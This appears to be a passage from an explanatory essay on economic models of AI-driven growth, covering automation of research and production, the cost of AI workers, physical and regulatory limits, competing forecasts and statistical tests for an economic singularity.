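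AI agents can keep improving themselves without further human help if each improvement they find enables them to find more than one new improvement. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which nobody can count in advance. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that there may be many in prompting and in the software around a finished model, where an agent can test an idea with few resources and try again. They expect fewer in pre-training, where finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of resources.

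## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

Better AI algorithms raise economic output only when somebody uses the resulting AI to produce something. Several other conditions must hold for faster AI progress to lead to faster economic growth.

- AI gets better at other work, as well as at improving itself.
- Machines can replace people in production, including physical work.
- People and firms invest enough to build those machines.
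- Energy, land, construction times and regulation leave room for the expansion.

### Skills that improve AI and skills that raise output

Cunningham and colleagues call an AI's ability to improve algorithms a narrow capability and its ability to raise economic output a broad one. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so progress inside a laboratory could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities might improve faster than broad ones because AI tends to improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and games. Finding out whether a new way of running a hospital ward works better takes much longer than checking whether a program runs faster.

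The pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency. Broad capability grows at the pass-through times g_A, the growth rate of efficiency. In the fully automated laboratory with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises g_A by about 7 per cent. If each doubling also cut the pass-through by 10 per cent, the growth rate of broad capability would fall by 3.5 per cent per doubling. After a thousandfold rise in efficiency, efficiency would be growing twice as fast as at the start, but broad capability would be growing 30 per cent more slowly.

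Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is the more likely of the two in the near term. They imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress stays slow in messier fields where data are scarce. But a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from much less data, which would help in every field. Trammell and Korinek suppose that AI needs about ten thousand times as much data as a person to learn a comparable skill. If that requirement keeps halving roughly every year, AI would need no more data than a person in about 13 years.

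### When machines do all the work of production

Suppose machines can do every job, including building more machines. Trammell and Korinek write output as

Y = AK + BL,

where A is what one unit of capital produces in a year and B is what one person produces. The machines multiply and the people don't, so AK eventually makes up almost all of output. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

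g_K = sA − d.

K does not appear on the right-hand side, so growth doesn't slow down as machines accumulate. Unlike in Solow's model, every machine supplies its own labour. If A is constant, output grows exponentially without any new ideas. The table assumes that people invest 20 per cent of output and that 5 per cent of machines wear out each year.

| Yearly output from $100 of machines | Long-run growth per year |
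|---|---|
| $40 | 3% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $175 | 30% |
| $300 | 55% |

The first row is close to what American capital produces today with human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, value that capital at $70 trillion. American output was $29 trillion in 2024, or about $41 for every $100 of capital. If fully automated machines produced no more than that per dollar, growth would be about 3 per cent, hardly faster than now. The third row meets Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by at least 30 per cent. Full automation therefore gives a constant growth rate, which is high only if machines produce a lot relative to what they cost.

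Growth accelerates only if A rises. Output then grows at g_A + sA − d, which is the Type I explosion of Aghion and colleagues. If A rises by 2 per cent a year from its value in the second row of the table, growth is 17 per cent at first and 37 per cent after 35 years, when A has doubled. Trammell and Korinek expect firms to try to raise A, because once labour no longer limits production, the most profitable inventions are usually those that help machines multiply faster.

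People's share of output falls towards zero in this model, but their wages don't have to fall. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages stay at B. If they are good but imperfect substitutes, people become slightly more useful as machines become more plentiful, and wages rise quickly. Wages can fall if investors move capital from the equipment people use into robots.

Machines might also become able to build more machines but not to provide what consumers want, such as childcare. Suppose capital has a weight of one third in producing consumer goods and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1. Capital growth of 30 per cent a year then raises consumption by only 10 per cent a year. If the elasticity is below 1, consumption grows only as fast as people get better at their part of the work.

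Machines that can do everything might be very expensive at first, but rising wages would eventually make them worth building. The average American worker uses about $424,000 of capital. If labour earns two thirds of income and capital one third, the worker earns twice as much as that capital does. A machine that could fully replace the worker would therefore be worth buying for up to about $850,000, assuming it lasted as long as other capital and cost nothing to run. This maximum price rises as the economy grows, so Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably happen eventually if it is possible at any price, even if the machines never get cheaper.

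### Why automating research may not be enough

Trammell and Korinek's main conclusion is that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. The two-equation model of capital and ideas helps explain the difference. In that model, growth explodes if σf/((1−α)β) is above 1, where machines do a share α of production and a share f of research. As α approaches 1, this ratio grows without limit, however large β is. If σ is 1 and β is 3.1, growth explodes when machines do 97 per cent of production, even if they do only a tenth of research.

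If people still do the work of production, that help is missing. The whole economy's r is about one third, so even fully automating research would then raise the long-run growth rate by only about 50%.

| What AI automates | Long-run growth in Trammell and Korinek's review |
|---|---|
| Production, while technology improves at a steady rate | the growth rate rises without limit |
| The same, but with land earning a fixed share of income | faster, but steady |
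| Research only | anything from no clear change to infinite output in finite time |
| Production and research | infinite output in finite time in most cases |

Even where automating research has only a modest long-run effect, it could bring a period of rapid progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. In the long run, making more chips would require more people, but in 2024 Americans spent less than 2 per cent of GDP on information-processing equipment, so that spending could still rise a great deal. The virtual researchers might also invent the machines that automate production. Research would then be the only automated activity for just a few years, and the long-run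 result for that case would never apply.

But research may need information that only the wider economy generates. Engineers learn a lot from how a product performs in use, and even a very large number of virtual researchers could run out of such information. In that case, research would speed up only as fast as production did.

### Paying for the machines

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap AI workers would have to be for investment alone to produce explosive growth, with no improvement in technology. In their model, people invest part of output in AI workers and part in ordinary capital, and labour of both kinds has a weight of 0.7 in production. Growth reaches 30 per cent a year if an AI worker as productive as an average American costs at most

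$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is again the share of output invested. Below that price growth is faster still, because the growth rate is proportional to s divided by the price to the power 0.7.

| Price of one AI worker | Growth, 20% of output invested | Growth, 40% invested |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 26% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $5,000 | 65% | 130% |

Their central estimate is $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs 10^16, the upper end of the estimates, the price is $150,000 and growth is only 6 per cent. The price of chips per operation had been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, the economy would move down one row of the table in about four years.

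These prices cover only computing. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that industrial robots for jobs such as welding cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, each AI worker would cost $115,000 and growth would be 7 per cent instead of 30. The model also leaves out depreciation. If chips and other capital lost 30 per cent of their value each year, people would have to invest 40 per cent of output to reach explosive growth. Some East Asian countries have invested that large a share.

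People who expect to be much richer soon may save less, but Trammell and Korinek show that this can't stop growth from accelerating under the usual assumptions about saving. Suppose machines earn 30 per cent a year and people discount the future by 2 per cent a year. If people dislike uneven consumption enough to let it grow at only half the difference between these rates, they still save enough for it to grow by 14 per cent a year. If machines improve and the return keeps rising, consumption growth rises too. Automation also shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it.

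Until AI has raised output much, the size of the economy sets a harder limit on AI spending. Spending that started at 2 per cent of GDP and doubled every year would exceed GDP within six years if the economy didn't grow. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration. AI companies pay for most of their research with investors' money instead of revenue, so they have to meet investors' expectations before the money runs out.

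### Land, energy and the time it takes to build

Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income. If that share stays fixed and machines do all the work, Trammell and Korinek calculate that output grows at g_A divided by the resource share. With g_A at 1 per cent a year and a 5 per cent share, output grows by 20 per cent a year. Today capital earns about a third of income, so the same calculation divides g_A by the remaining two thirds and gives 1.5 per cent.

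That growth is fast but steady, because g_A is constant. But it can accelerate if higher output also pays for more research. Let D be the percentage rise in output from 1 per cent more of everything that investment can increase. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if D + r is above 1. With their r of 0.32 for the whole economy, D must be above 0.68. If resources have a 5 per cent share, D is 0.95.

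This reasoning assumes that more machines can always make up for less land or energy. If they can't, a scarce resource takes a growing share of income and eventually limits output. Growth then depends on ideas for using the resource better, and if r is below 1, growth slows again even if every job is automated.

Physical limits leave room for a large expansion before that. The world uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the ground in sunlight. If energy use rose in proportion to output, it would take 32 years of growth at 30 per cent a year to close that gap. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If they expanded in proportion to output at the same growth rate, they would fill that land in 16 years. An explosion within these limits could be short, but output would rise more than sixtyfold before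 the land ran out.

Construction times may be a more immediate problem, since a power station takes years to build. China's economy has grown by 10 per cent a year for long periods and by about 15 per cent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that to about 30 per cent is plausible if AI helps with the building. But China was copying existing factories and technology, while an AI-driven boom would have to expand the world's most advanced industries, such as chipmaking.

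### Laws and local opposition

Governments could also slow the expansion by limiting large training runs, restricting the data that companies may train on, or requiring people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. A supervision requirement would create a task that AI cannot take over, so it could restrict output well beyond courts and hospitals.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments that restricted AI would be giving up enormous wealth and military power. Enforcement would also get harder as better algorithms let people train powerful AI on fewer chips. They cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. Smugglers got the workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had repealed the bans.

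But England was trying to stop other countries from using its machines, which is harder than stopping their use at home. Nuclear power is a less encouraging precedent for fast growth, because many governments restricted it despite its value. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI offers far greater benefits, so controlling it would be more like controlling nuclear weapons, which has delayed their spread but not stopped it.

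Local opposition is already stopping some data-centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. That total is small next to the $500 billion that Americans spent on information-processing equipment in 2024 alone. The cancellations would matter more if opposition spread to the places where developers went next.

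### Why the forecasts are so far apart

In an earlier and much-cited forecast, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that firms could profitably give to AI in that time, a little under 5 per cent, by an average cost saving of around 15 per cent. The multiplication is hard to dispute, but the inputs came from studies of AI before it could work unaided for hours. If AI took over 30 per cent of tasks and cut their cost by 30 per cent, the same method would give 9 per cent, still without counting the effect of faster research.

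*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) includes research but reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. In one of its models, human researchers produce two kinds of knowledge, AI algorithms and everything else, and each kind makes researchers in the other field more productive. The paper sets λ at 0.8 for both kinds, and β at 0.4 for AI and 3.1 for other knowledge. If the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, AI knowledge eventually grows by 5.2 per cent a year and other knowledge by 1.6 per cent. In a simulation using American population forecasts, AI knowledge grows explosively for about ten years and then slows down.

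The absence of a lasting explosion depends heavily on the β for AI. With these values, 1 per cent more AI knowledge eventually brings 0.26 per cent more of the other kind, which in turn brings 0.52 per cent more AI knowledge, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Almeida and colleagues based their β of 0.4 on research on computer chips, but the chip figures published by Bloom and colleagues give 0.2. With that value, 1 per cent more AI knowledge eventually leads to a further 1.03 per cent, and growth accelerates, though very slowly at first.

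Some of the model's long-run results are also impossible. When the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the model implies that the stock of AI knowledge shrinks by 5.2 per cent a year. But the idea production function never gives a negative number of new ideas, so the stock's growth can only fall towards zero. The larger disagreement is about AI itself, since Almeida and colleagues keep researchers human and set aside as science fiction AI that can do all human work.

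GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model, makes the opposite assumption. In GATE, investors choose how much computing power to buy, and more computing power lets AI do more tasks, until it can do them all. Trammell and Korinek write that GATE and a similar model forecast near-complete automation of research within several years, followed by rapid economic growth, but that both models contain speculative elements.

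In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, whether growth barely rises or explodes depends on the pace of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. If automation eventually makes the economy a hundred times larger, growth averages 58 per cent a year if this takes ten years, but only 6 per cent if it takes eighty. Slow automation can still end in a burst of growth, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose σ is one half, machines are plentiful and AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year. Output rises by 4 per cent when the share of tasks done by humans falls from 50 to 49 per cent, by 23 per cent when it falls from 10 to 9, and by 56 per cent when it falls from 5 to 4.

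Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of preventing it, the chance that none did would be only 39 per cent. But the objections are connected. For example, if AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once. If AI can do nearly all work, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they call any estimate below 20 per cent unreasonably low.

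| Forecast | Growth | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | at most 0.7% more productivity in ten years | AI does under 5% of tasks |
| Almeida and colleagues | a short burst, then growth follows population | researchers stay human |
| Jones and Tonetti | 2.5% a year by 2075, or infinite income around 2060 | the pace of automation |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | even odds of 30% a year this century | AI can do nearly all work |
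| GATE | rapid growth within years | computing power buys automation |

These forecasts therefore differ mostly because forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do, and when. Economists who accept that machines will soon do nearly all work mostly get fast growth from their models, including the models that give slow growth when people keep a large share of the work.

### Looking for a singularity in the statistics

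In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of such growth in economic data. If machines were becoming able to drive growth by themselves, they would replace people more easily, and capital would earn a rising share of income. Computers and software, the fastest-improving kind of capital, would make up a growing share of all capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The table gives his results as Trammell and Korinek summarise them.

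| Sign to look for | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | the elasticity is still not above 1 |
| Economic growth speeds up | no rise |
| Information technology takes over the capital stock | no steep rise in its share |
| Capital's share of income climbs | a modest rise at most, which other causes explain |

They report that extending the data to 2025 changes none of these conclusions. The supply chains for robots and computers also show little sign of machines building more machines with less and less human help. Investment is the figure most likely to have changed since then, because the stock of AI chips has been growing several-fold a year.

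These tests can give very late warning. Suppose self-replicating machines produce 0.1 per cent of output today, and their output grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the economy grows by 2 per cent.

| Years from now | Machines' share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 11% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 59% | 19% |

For the first ten years, ordinary ups and downs would hide the change in total growth. Statisticians could detect it much earlier if they measured machines' share of output separately. An acceleration that began inside AI laboratories could be even harder to detect, because production would barely change until the laboratories' inventions reached it. Trammell and Korinek therefore think that ordinary economic data cannot rule out a research-led explosion.

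Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and others, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, that implies employment about 0.6 per cent lower than it would be without AI.

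Official output figures may miss some of the benefit, since many people use AI for free. Cunningham and colleagues mention experiments that asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The results suggest that chatbots are worth far more to users than companies earn from them. In the past, such omissions were small compared with overall growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. Free chatbots would have to add vastly more than that to hide growth of 30 per cent a year.
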